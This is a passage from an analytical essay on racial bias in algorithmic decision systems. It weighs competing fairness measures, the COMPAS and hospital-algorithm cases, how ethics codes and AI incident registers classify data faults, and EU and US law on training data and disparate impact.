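Under the assumption Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal," racial groups have the same distribution of potential, and differences in their records come from distortion, such as test questions that work differently for Black pupils. If that is true, equal admission rates undo the distortion. The researchers prove that each assumption justifies its own measure, but a university cannot use the proofs to determine which assumption is correct. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) makes the same point about courts,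 which can record arrests but usually cannot measure actual reoffending.

"We're all equal" also has a moral reading. Someone may accept that one group currently has less of some ability, for instance because of worse schools, and still think that a university should not hold this against the group's members. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but a more accurate test would not resolve this person's objection, because they don't dispute the test's accuracy.

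Each measure can do harm when its assumption is false. If test scores understate the potential of Black applicants, treating people with similar scores alike carries that error into the decisions. If groups differ in the relevant quality, equal selection rates disadvantage the group that has more of it.

Both assumptions failed for the hospital algorithm that predicted medical costs, because costs understated the needs of Black patients, who were also sicker on average than white patients. Black patients made up about 12% of those in the study and got 17.7% of the automatic places under the biased algorithm. Imposing equal selection rates would have made the bias worse by reducing their share to about 12%.

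*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that whether someone trusts the data does not determine whether they should compare individuals or groups. Calibration is a group measure, but it relies on the recorded outcomes being accurate. A measure of similarity between individuals can allow for distortion in the data. If a university believes that a test understates one group's ability by 50 points, it can treat a score of 600 from that group as similar to 650 from another. The disagreement is about whether the test actually understates that group's ability by that amount.

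### Does fairness cost public safety?

Critics of fairness measures argue that enforcing them makes risk scores less accurate, so courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that these critics measure accuracy by how well the scores predict arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a model can become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting crime.

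They first estimated how much race affects COMPAS scores, using 60,789 scores that ProPublica had released. They used three methods to compare Black people with others who had similar recorded characteristics. The first gives more weight to kinds of people who are scarce in either group, until the two groups resemble each other. The second pairs each Black person with a similar person of another race and discards anyone without a match. The third, a causal forest, repeatedly splits the data into sets of similar people and compares scores within each set. The estimates ranged from 12% to 19%, which they interpret as how much higher a Black person's score is than that of a similar person of another race.

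The accuracy of such estimates depends on which characteristics they adjust for. The article describes its estimates as adjusted for criminal history, but the variables it lists do not include the number of earlier offences. Part of the 12% to 19% may therefore reflect criminal records. However, adjusting for those records could hide some of the bias, because heavier policing can produce longer records.

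The article also describes the 12% to 19% as a gap in reoffending, which is different from a gap in scores. It treats the similarity to an 11% racial gap in pretrial detention as strong evidence that biased arrest data are responsible, but gaps of similar size can have different causes.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then trained a common type of model on the same data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They conclude that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data. But the labels were COMPAS's own scores, and Northpointe did not build COMPAS from this data. The experiment shows that a model trained to imitate COMPAS can exaggerate its disparities, but it does not show whether COMPAS amplified the bias in its own training data.

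They then forced models to satisfy a fairness measure and compared the predictions with actual rearrests. The model with nearly equal selection rates put about 98% of Black defendants and 99% of others into a single category. The article gives opposite definitions of "false positive" in different places, but its figures make sense if that category is low risk. Any model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction will have nearly equal selection rates, so this is a poor test of what is lost by enforcing fairness.

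They adjusted another model towards equal error rates, and its accuracy at predicting rearrest hardly changed, falling from 74.6% to 74.2% for Black defendants and from 78.5% to 77.5% for others. On the same reading of the categories, though, the mix of errors changed a great deal. Among the 621 Black defendants in the test, 69 fewer got a wrong high-risk rating, but the model missed 71 more who were rearrested.

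Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad each error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. By those estimates, the change would do a lot of harm unless many of the 71 arrests reflect police attention more than dangerous conduct. The data cannot show whether they do, because nobody observed who actually reoffended.

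Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little. Their central argument is that the constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects by no more than the bias in arrest records. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of lost safety based on arrests alone, but showing that the loss is small would require a separate measure of offending.

Their article draws the same lesson from an earlier study of mortgages, in which a model approved 12,494 Black applicants with a fairness constraint, up from 4,722 without it. The false positive rate rose by 362%, but a "false positive" here was someone whom a lender had turned down, because the data recorded lenders' decisions and not whether borrowers repaid. Some of those people might have repaid their loans.

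### Fair measures of a bad system

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook on fairness and machine learning with Barocas and Hardt, now thinks the debate over measures has drawn attention away from larger questions. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that unequal error rates can be a useful warning of discrimination, but that designers should never treat a fairness measure as a constraint to satisfy.

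He asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have been locking people up for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Defendants would still have struggled to understand or challenge their scores. Equal error rates will not satisfy someone who objects on these grounds.

Narayanan also points to software that screens job applicants. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that digitally adding a bookshelf behind the applicant raised the score considerably. A program that picked applicants at random would have equal selection rates and equal error rates for every racial group, so it could pass an audit based on those measures even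 though its choices had no relation to who could do the job.

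## Data fault or fairness principle: how the problem is classified

Ethics codes treat fairness as a broad principle, not a formula, and those that mention faulty training data usually put it under this principle. Registers of AI incidents, which collect reports of systems that caused or could have caused harm, mostly classify racial bias as discrimination, though some also record a technical cause.

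How the problem is classified affects who has to act. An organisation that sees a racial disparity as a data fault will probably hand it to the engineers who prepare the data. If it sees the disparity as unfair, it also has to involve the managers who decided what the system is for.

### The Harvard mapping of ethics codes

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compares 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies, campaign groups and other bodies. It sorts the individual principles into eight themes, including privacy, accountability and human control of technology.

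"Fairness and non-discrimination" was the only theme that appeared in all 36 documents. It contains six principles: non-discrimination and the prevention of bias, representative and high-quality data, fairness, equality, inclusiveness in design, and inclusiveness in impact. Non-discrimination and the prevention of bias appeared in 32 documents (89%) and representative and high-quality data in 13 (36%), so at least nine documents contained both.

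In this classification, good data are a means of preventing discrimination. Fjeld and colleagues link the data principle to the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", and say that data should match the population on which an organisation will use the system. They add that even representative data can carry historical bias. At least 19 of the 36 codes opposed discrimination without including a principle about data.

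The percentages count the documents that contain a principle but don't measure how much weight each document gives it, so a code with one sentence about data counts as much as a code with a chapter. The mapping also doesn't cover what organisations did, only what they had written by 2019.

Fjeld and colleagues criticise some of the codes for blaming discrimination mainly on biased data. They think the concern is justified but warn that it leads to a "narrow solution", the use of unbiased datasets, which assumes that such datasets exist. For example, the lender whose files correctly show that Black applicants have less wealth could not remove that difference by making the files more accurate.

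### Four codes compared

Some codes address faulty data under more than one principle. The European Union's expert group on AI published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. One of them, "privacy and data governance", covers the quality of data, including errors and socially constructed biases. Another covers diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, repeats the group's warning under fairness that datasets may be incomplete or contain historic bias, and its advice that developers remove discriminatory bias during collection where possible.

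The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), revised in 2024, list fairness alongside human rights and privacy among the values that AI developers and users should respect. That passage sets no standard for training data. Representative datasets appear later, in advice to governments about investing in research, and even there the stated purpose is to keep AI research free of harmful bias.

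The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a US agency, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "fair – with harmful bias managed". Under that heading, it describes bias from unrepresentative samples as well as bias in institutions and human judgement. It warns that reducing harmful bias does not necessarily make a system fair. For example, a system may make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be unusable for people with disabilities.

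The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, goes furthest in treating data quality as part of fairness. It divides fairness into six parts. The first, "data fairness", requires datasets to be representative, suitable for the purpose, relevant, accurately measured and generalisable. Its 2019 guide for the public sector, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, already included the idea.

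| Code | Where data come under fairness | Where data also appear |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Avoidance of unfair bias | Quality and integrity of data, under privacy and data governance |
| OECD, revised 2024 | No specific standard for data | Representative datasets, under research investment; traceable datasets, under accountability |
| NIST, 2023 | Bias from unrepresentative samples | Realistic test data, under validity and reliability |
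| Turing Institute | Data fairness, one of six parts of fairness | A separate workbook on data stewardship |

It makes sense to list data faults under both data quality and fairness. A hospital whose records contain wrong blood-pressure readings for 5% of all patients has a data-quality problem. If the readings are wrong for 2% of white patients and 12% of Black patients, it also has a fairness problem.

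The Turing Institute's definition of data fairness doesn't distinguish between these cases, because none of its five requirements mentions discrimination. Accurate data about an unequal society can also meet the definition. The institute covers such data in other parts of its scheme. "Application fairness" concerns whether a system's purpose makes injustice worse, and "model design and development fairness" concerns, among other things, the outcome developers choose to predict. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), the workbook that sets out this scheme, treats non-discrimination and equality as the core of fairness, despite wide disagreement about what else the word means.

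People who build AI systems also treat unbiased data as part of fairness. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) reports interviews with designers and developers, who understood fairness as decisions based on unbiased data, as non-discrimination, and as an equal distribution of benefits and burdens. A system that bases its decisions on unbiased data can still discriminate or distribute benefits and burdens unequally.

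### Sorting by cause and sorting by harm

Doctors can sort injuries by the damage to the body or by its cause. Hospitals can use a count of fractures to plan their beds, and cities can use a count of falls and car crashes to help prevent them. Neither count can replace the other, because a fall may cause only a bruise and a fracture may come from a crash.

Racial discrimination is a kind of harm, and faulty training data are one possible cause of it. Faulty data can also lead to harms unrelated to race, such as when a driverless car trained on too little data from snowy roads hits a pedestrian. A racial disparity can also have other causes, such as a badly chosen threshold.

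*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes two schemes that annotators apply to the same incidents in the database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University classifies harms, and the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) scheme classifies technical causes.

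CSET counts an incident as AI harm only if someone or something suffered a harm that annotators can link directly to the behaviour of an AI system. Annotators also record whether the system treated people differently and on what basis. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, race is the most common basis, with 43 incidents, compared with 21 for sex. Thirty-seven of those 43 incidents meet CSET's definition of harm.

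The CSET scheme separates studies of training data from incidents that involve the AI system itself, on the grounds that a fault in the data need not cause harm because developers may correct for it. For example, a collection of mostly white faces does not harm travellers while it is unused.

GMF annotators have a harder job, because news reports rarely explain how a system works. They mark a technical failure as "known" if it almost certainly contributed to the incident and "potential" if it probably did, and attach a supporting passage from the report. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "limited dataset" is the most common potential failure, with 26 incidents, but it is not among the five most common known ones. "Distributional bias", roughly a skewed mix of examples, is known in 39 incidents and potential in 25. These figures cover incidents of every kind, so they don't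 measure how many racial disparities came from faulty data. They suggest that outsiders often have to guess when they blame a shortage of data.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sort risks into seven domains. One of these, "discrimination and toxicity", has separate categories for unfair discrimination and for unequal performance across groups. For causes, the scheme records only whether a person or an AI mainly caused the risk, whether the outcome was expected, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. If the recorded cause is "AI", a reader can't tell whether the fault was in the data, the model or the threshold. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* adds scores for the severity of ten kinds of harm.

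The OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds and sorts news about AI incidents. *Event Registry data* describes the method the monitor used until November 2024. A language model sorted incidents by severity, type of harm, affected group, industry and AI principle. The principles included "fairness" and "privacy and data governance", but there was no category for a technical cause. The model read only three sentences from each article. In tests it chose the right severity 76% of the time and the right type of harm 57% of the time, so small differences between its totals are unreliable.

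| Scheme | What it mainly records | Likely place for racial bias from faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm | Differential treatment based on race |
| GMF | Technical cause | Distributional bias or limited dataset |
| MIT | Domain of risk, with who caused it, when, and whether they expected it | Discrimination and toxicity |
| OECD monitor, before November 2024 | Harm, people affected and AI principle | Fairness |

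A classification scheme can record both the cause of an incident and the harm that resulted. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) sorts privacy and ethics incidents by their causes, the parties responsible and the consequences. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* sorts incidents by how the harm came about, with separate categories for failures of the AI and failures of the people overseeing it.

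### How often racial discrimination appears

For *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), Wei and Zhou read reports of 150 incidents from 2010 to 2021, mainly from the AI Incident Database, and developed their own categories as they went.

| Category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate use (bad performance) | 48 |
| Racial discrimination | 38 |
| Physical safety | 32 |
| Unfair algorithm (evaluation) | 22 |
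| Gender discrimination | 19 |
| Privacy | 12 |
| Unethical or illegal use | 11 |
| Mental health | 4 |

The figures add up to 186 because one incident can belong to several categories. Wei and Zhou's figure of 20.4% for racial discrimination is its share of the 186 category assignments; its share of the 150 incidents is 25.3%. Neither percentage estimates how common racial discrimination is among AI systems, since the researchers chose incidents that had detailed reports, and journalists report some kinds of failure more readily than others.

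The categories are based on different criteria. "Racial discrimination" describes a harm, "bad performance" describes a system that fell short of expectations, and "unfair algorithm" covers systems that score or evaluate people, such as one that gave teachers poor ratings without explanation. A New Zealand passport checker that rejected an Asian man's photograph because his eyes were supposedly closed could count as both bad performance and racial discrimination.

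None of the eight categories refers to training data. The two researchers coded the incidents separately and agreed perfectly on which involved racial discrimination. The count of 38 is therefore a fairly reliable reading of the reports, but their agreement does not show that either researcher could have identified what caused the discrimination.

### How the register files police face matching

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1305* concerns the UK police searches that produced more false positives for Black and Asian people. The entry is classified only under the MIT scheme. An automatic classifier filed the incident under "unequal performance across groups" and recorded that an AI caused it, unintentionally and after deployment.

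Each of these descriptions leaves out something important. Police chiefs had ordered the use of a less biased threshold and then reversed that order, so people as well as software caused the later errors. "Unintentional" is also doubtful for that period, because this field in the MIT scheme records whether the outcome was expected, and the chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. "After deployment" is correct for the errors, but if faulty training data contributed to them, that fault existed before any police force used the software.

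The entry lists the developer as unknown, although the government's test report names Cognitec. The entry also has no field for faulty data. Such a field would rightly be empty here, because nobody has published evidence that Cognitec's training data caused the disparity.

The AI Incident Database files other well-known cases under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation". One is the hospital algorithm that used cost in place of medical need (*Incident 124*). Another is the crime-forecasting program PredPol, whose data input is listed as "crime statistics", with no indication of whether they were at fault.

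In the hospital's case, unfair discrimination is hard to distinguish from unequal performance. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but it underestimated the needs of Black patients. Whether its performance was unequal depends on what it should have predicted, so anyone classifying the case has to decide that first.

### The argument for a data fault

Classifying by data fault is useful mainly because it can lead to a repair. Suppose two skin-cancer apps miss twice as many cancers on dark skin as on light skin. One was trained on too few pictures of dark skin. The other was trained on plenty, but its threshold for flagging cancer is too high for pictures from the cheaper cameras that most of its dark-skinned users have. The term "racial discrimination" describes both apps equally well, but collecting more pictures of dark skin would help only the first.

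Developers can test a claim that faulty data causes a racial disparity by adding the missing examples or changing the labels, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the disparity shrinks. A claim that a system is unfair often has no comparable test, because people may agree on every error rate and still disagree about fairness.

Responsibility for a specific fault is also easier to assign. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* advises teams that get data from another organisation to ask how it was collected and what biases are known. Responsibility lies largely with the supplier if it gave a false answer, or with the developer if it never asked.

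Narayanan criticises the whole debate but gives this view some support. He finds that companies and governments have generally been willing to act in the few cases where the problem really was a discriminatory algorithm. Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening program that was biased against women, and a UK police force changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. A clear diagnosis made these responses possible, but he adds that none of them would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal pressure.

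The data view is hard to apply because companies often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely establish that faulty data caused a disparity. A register that accepted only proven data faults would leave out many disparities that researchers have measured well.

### The argument for unfairness

Accurate data can lead to unfair treatment. In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. According to Narayanan, Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Amazon attributed its choices to cost and efficiency. Narayanan does not know the details, but infers from similar cases that the system reflected segregation, income and shopping patterns. If so, the disparity could have arisen even if every address and order in the data was correct.

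Someone who holds the data view can reply that these data were biased because they came from a segregated society. But this changes the meaning of "biased" from "wrong or unrepresentative" to "correctly describing something unjust". Using the word this way requires first judging what is unjust, which is the judgement the data view was supposed to avoid.

The fairness view also makes explicit that someone has to choose what counts as a right decision. A Cambridge University Press chapter, *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), distinguishes procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision-maker reaches a decision, from substantive fairness, which concerns the result. It gives the example of an automatic system that fines every speeding driver the same amount. The system treats politicians like everyone else, but it also fines someone rushing to see a sick relative in hospital. That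 driver's speed reading is as accurate as any other, so better data cannot settle whether the driver deserves leniency.

The chapter makes a similar point about hiring. An employer may try to be neutral by ignoring race and looking only at merit, but the designers of its hiring system still have to define a good employee. Their definition may favour people who already follow the social rules of the majority, or who had more chances to develop the skills it rewards. Asking the employer for a rational justification is a weak safeguard, because software that searches for correlations can make almost any characteristic look relevant.

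Nearly everyone accepts fairness as a category but few agree on what it requires, which is the opposite of the weakness of data faults. All 36 documents in the Harvard mapping had a theme of fairness and non-discrimination, but an engineer who learns only that a disparity "breaches fairness" does not know what to change.

Not every data fault is unfair, either. A faulty thermometer that adds half a degree to everyone's temperature spoils a dataset without putting any racial group at a disadvantage. So a data fault is neither necessary for unfairness, as the delivery case suggests, nor enough to produce it. This favours classifying a racial disparity as a fairness problem and recording the data fault as its cause where there is evidence of one. A register with two fields can easily do this, but it will be harder for an organisation that assigns each problem to a single department.

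### Should the system exist?

Both views concern what is wrong with a system already in use. Narayanan objects that this focus can distract from whether anyone should use the system. He calls fairness repairs to hiring software a "bandage for a bandage". In his account, employers don't know how to choose good staff and use the software to avoid facing that problem, so repairing the software doesn't solve it.

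His objection is strongest where a decision takes away someone's liberty. He cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detaining someone before trial. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people who pose that high a risk. If they are right, neither correct labels nor equal error rates would justify using a score like COMPAS to detain anyone.

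A disparity can also arise after the software has produced its score. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Research that Narayanan quotes found that this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more in response to the scores than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Neither an audit of the training data nor a fairness measure that used only the scores would have revealed this.

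Narayanan thinks democratic politics, not scholarship, should decide how much disparity is acceptable. This is reasonable for Amazon's delivery areas, where no formula can determine how far a company must make up for past segregation. But he reports that redistributive policies remain broadly unpopular in the United States, so a minority that had to wait for public opinion to change could face the disparity for a long time. A fairness principle is useful partly because it gives people a claim that does not depend on majority support.

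He also admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms. Without that evidence, his argument is a good reason to ask whether a system should exist before repairing it, but it does little to justify leaving a harmful system unrepaired while the larger debate continues.

### Three cases

*Gender Shades* found that commercial software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. This case suits the data view best because the errors could be recognized without a theory of justice, and the companies could repair the fault, as newer versions made far fewer errors. However, because the companies keep their training data secret, a careful GMF annotator should call a data cause "potential" rather than "known".

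The fairness view explains why anyone found the fault. Overall error rates hid it, and the researchers discovered it only because they thought darker-skinned women deserved a separate count. Whether the software should exist also turned out to matter. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender, even though it had already nearly closed the gap in its error rates.

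The hospital's care-management algorithm is a less clear case of a data fault. A new label removed most of the disparity, but the original cost records were accurate. They were a faulty label only for finding the patients with the greatest medical need. An insurer that wanted to find the patients who would cost it most could have called the same label correct, and Black patients would still have received fewer places in the program than their health warranted.

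Treating the bias as a data fault therefore helps explain how to repair this algorithm, but only after someone has decided that the programme exists to help sick people. The Turing Institute's scheme fits the case well, because choosing what to predict is a matter of fair model design as well as accurate data.

Narayanan's objection has less force here, since a hospital with too few places has to choose among patients somehow, and its doctors had corrected little of the bias. He would still ask whether the hospital has to have so few places. He cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending money to help more people than by spending it to predict better who needs help most.

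Policing records are the hardest of the three cases for both views. The data view applies easily when officers planted drugs, because the records are false. But if officers patrolled one district more heavily, the arrests they recorded may all have happened. The records are then faulty only as a measure of crime, and most offences have no independent measure to correct them against.

On the fairness view, unequal police attention can be objectionable even when the true crime rates are unknown. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that the fewer white residents an area had, the more likely PredPol was to predict crime there. A deputy police chief in Elgin, whose department had stopped using the software, likened it to "policing bias-by-proxy". But the pattern alone doesn't show how much of the police attention was unjustified. People in a district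 with more crime may want more police protection, and fair allocation requires weighing that against the burden of being watched.

The case of Robert McDaniel shows why a correct forecast is not enough. Chicago police visited McDaniel because he was on their "heat list". According to the OECD's *Predictive Policing AI Leads to Harm Through Racial Bias in Chicago* (2023), the system had flagged him as likely to be involved in a shooting, and the police attention that followed led indirectly to his being shot. An auditor who compared the forecast with the outcome would have to count it as accurate.

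## What the law requires of the data and of the outcome

Unlike the ethics codes, the laws that apply to racial bias in AI are binding. They include duties about data and duties about results. A developer can be liable for breaching a duty about data even if its system treats every racial group alike, and an organisation can be liable for its system's results even if its data are complete and correct.

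| Law | Do good data excuse a discriminatory result? | Are bad data unlawful without one? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | No, because discrimination law still applies | Yes |
| EU and UK bans on indirect discrimination | No, but the organisation may be able to justify the result | No |
| US employment law (Title VII) | No, but the employer may be able to show a business need | No |
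| US federal rules that agencies rewrote in 2025 and 2026 | No excuse is needed if the result was unintended | No |
| UK equality duty on public bodies | They do not excuse a failure to check for bias | Failing to check is unlawful, whatever the data are like |

### The EU's rules for training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets standards for the data behind "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, credit scoring and many police uses, and some medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current wording. Training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers ("providers" in the Act) must also look for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental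 rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and act on any they find.

Most of the faults that can cause a racial disparity have a counterpart in Article 10.

| Fault | What Article 10 requires |
|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | Data with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used |
| Wrong labels | Proper management of labelling, and as few errors as possible |
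| A label that measures something else, such as cost in place of medical need | A statement of what the developer assumes the data measure |
| Patrols that generate their own evidence | A check for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs |
| A model that moves to a different setting | Data that reflect the place and circumstances of use |
| Accurate records of an unequal society | A check for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination |

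The last row shows that a duty about data depends partly on rules about outcomes. If the records are accurate, a developer can decide whether they contain this kind of bias only by asking which results the law forbids.

"Sufficiently representative" is also vague. A dataset can match the population and still contain too few people from a minority for a model to work well for them. The Act sets no minimum number of examples and does not require equal error rates. A separate article requires providers to describe how well a system works for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

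A provider that breaks Article 10 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even if nobody can show that the system discriminated. A provider can also follow Article 10 and still break discrimination law.

The Act bans a few uses of AI regardless of how good the data are. One is predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of the person or their personality traits. A police "heat list" like the one that included Robert McDaniel in Chicago might fall under this ban, depending on what else officers relied on.

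### Permission to use data about race

Developers who want to compare error rates between racial groups need to know people's race, but EU data protection law prohibits using this data unless an exception applies. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed the data to find and correct bias.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which extends this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to the regulation's preamble, bias can arise in these cases too, for example in tools that score applications for public permits.

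Under Article 4a, using the data must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply. The organisation must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- restrict re-use and protect people's identities, for example by replacing names with codes
- control and document who has access
- keep the data away from other parties
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the period for keeping them ends
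- record why it needed them.

Suppose a bank has two million customers and wants to know whether its credit model rejects too many creditworthy people from one ethnic group. If a sample of 5,000 customers would measure the gap precisely enough, recording everyone's ethnicity would be hard to defend as strictly necessary. The bank would also have to explain why it could not use artificial customer records instead. It could answer that real records can give more accurate measurements, as Ibrahim and colleagues found for some groups of patients.

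The European Commission first proposed a weaker test of "necessity". The Council and the Parliament raised it to strict necessity, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026) reports that the EU's data protection regulators had asked for the stricter test in January 2026. According to Mondaq, the regulators also wanted to limit the exception to cases where the possible harm from bias was serious enough. The final text partly adopts this limit. Outside the high-risk category, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

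Campaigners still object to the exception. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other groups, warns that it could make the use of sensitive data in AI routine. The paper argues that replacing names with codes is weak protection because AI tools can now easily identify the people involved. It adds that misuse of the data is harder to spot in systems outside the high-risk category, because most of the Act's other requirements don't apply to them.

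The gap in oversight is a serious concern, but refusing the exception would make racial disparities harder to find. Some of the safeguards could also hinder efforts to find bias. An organisation that deletes the data after correcting a model will have to collect them again to check the next version. The condition about other parties, read literally, would also stop the organisation from giving the records to outside researchers like those who discovered the bias in the US hospital algorithm.

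Article 4a permits organisations outside the original exception to look for bias but does not oblige them to do so.

### The duty starts later than the permission

The 2026 regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 10. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the new dates.

| Type of system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
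| AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

As of December 2026, developers of high-risk systems may use data on race to look for bias, but Article 10 does not yet require them to do so. According to the regulation's preamble, the requirement was delayed because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The data protection regulators accepted that there were objective reasons for a delay but worried about its effect on fundamental rights.

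A hiring system on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. EDRi points out that this gives companies a reason to launch early. A model with faulty training data could stay in use for years without having to meet the standard.

### Indirect discrimination

EU law prohibits some discriminatory results, whatever caused them. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The directive covers employment, education, healthcare, housing and other goods and services.

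A Bulgarian case shows how this can apply where no data are wrong. An electricity company put its meters about six metres up on poles in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them, and at a normal height elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a practice like this could be discriminatory even though it applied to everyone in the district, and left it to a Bulgarian court to decide whether it was justified. A model that gave people worse terms because of their postcode could raise the same issue.

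Accurate records may help an organisation show that a practice achieves its aim, but they are not a sufficient defence, because the practice must also be necessary. A lender would struggle to justify its model if it could predict repayment equally well with one that rejected fewer people from a minority. Faulty data breach the directive only if they put people at a disadvantage.

EU law sets no fixed threshold for how large the disadvantage must be. Courts can therefore consider the circumstances, but a developer cannot be sure in advance which disparities are lawful.

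### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

The US counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a company that required a high-school diploma or test scores for jobs that people without them could do well. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

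The worker must first show that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have met the same need with less disparity.

In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for the first step. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is 35/50, or 70%, which is below the threshold.

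The rule is a loose version of equal selection rates, and it can mislead. With 20 applicants from each group, selection rates of 50% and 35% fail at a ratio of 0.70, but the difference is only 10 people against 7 and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants from each group, rates of 50% and 41% pass at 0.82, although chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. Courts therefore often look at statistical significance as well. The rule can also miss a large difference in rejection rates. Selection rates of 95% and 80% pass at 0.84, yet the second group is rejected four times as often as the first.

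An employer can face a claim under Title VII even if its model was trained on good data, because the first step of the claim concerns only the effect of a practice. Bad data matter mainly at the second step, where the employer will find it hard to show that the model is related to the job if its labels do not measure how well people do the job.

### The federal government turns against disparate impact

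In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order also told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include such liability, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) tells investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges |
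| December 2025 | The Justice Department removes disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money |
| April 2026 | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau completes a rule that ends its use in lending enforcement |
| June 2026 | The Justice Department issues an opinion against the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines |
| June 2026 | The Transportation Department removes it from its rules for recipients of federal money |
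| July 2026 | The health department does the same |

The law firm Dorsey (2025) reports the EEOC's directive, and Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes the lending rule. LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title VI regulations* reports that the health department acted without first asking for public comments. A tracker by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program shows that the housing department has also proposed to rescind some of its provisions.

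The effect of the changes depends heavily on the law behind them. The rules for recipients of federal money, including most hospitals, enforce Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue under the disparate-impact parts of such rules, so only the agencies could enforce them. When an agency deletes those parts, nobody can enforce them. A hospital that used medical cost in place of medical need, without intending to disadvantage Black patients, would no longer break the health department's Title VI rules.

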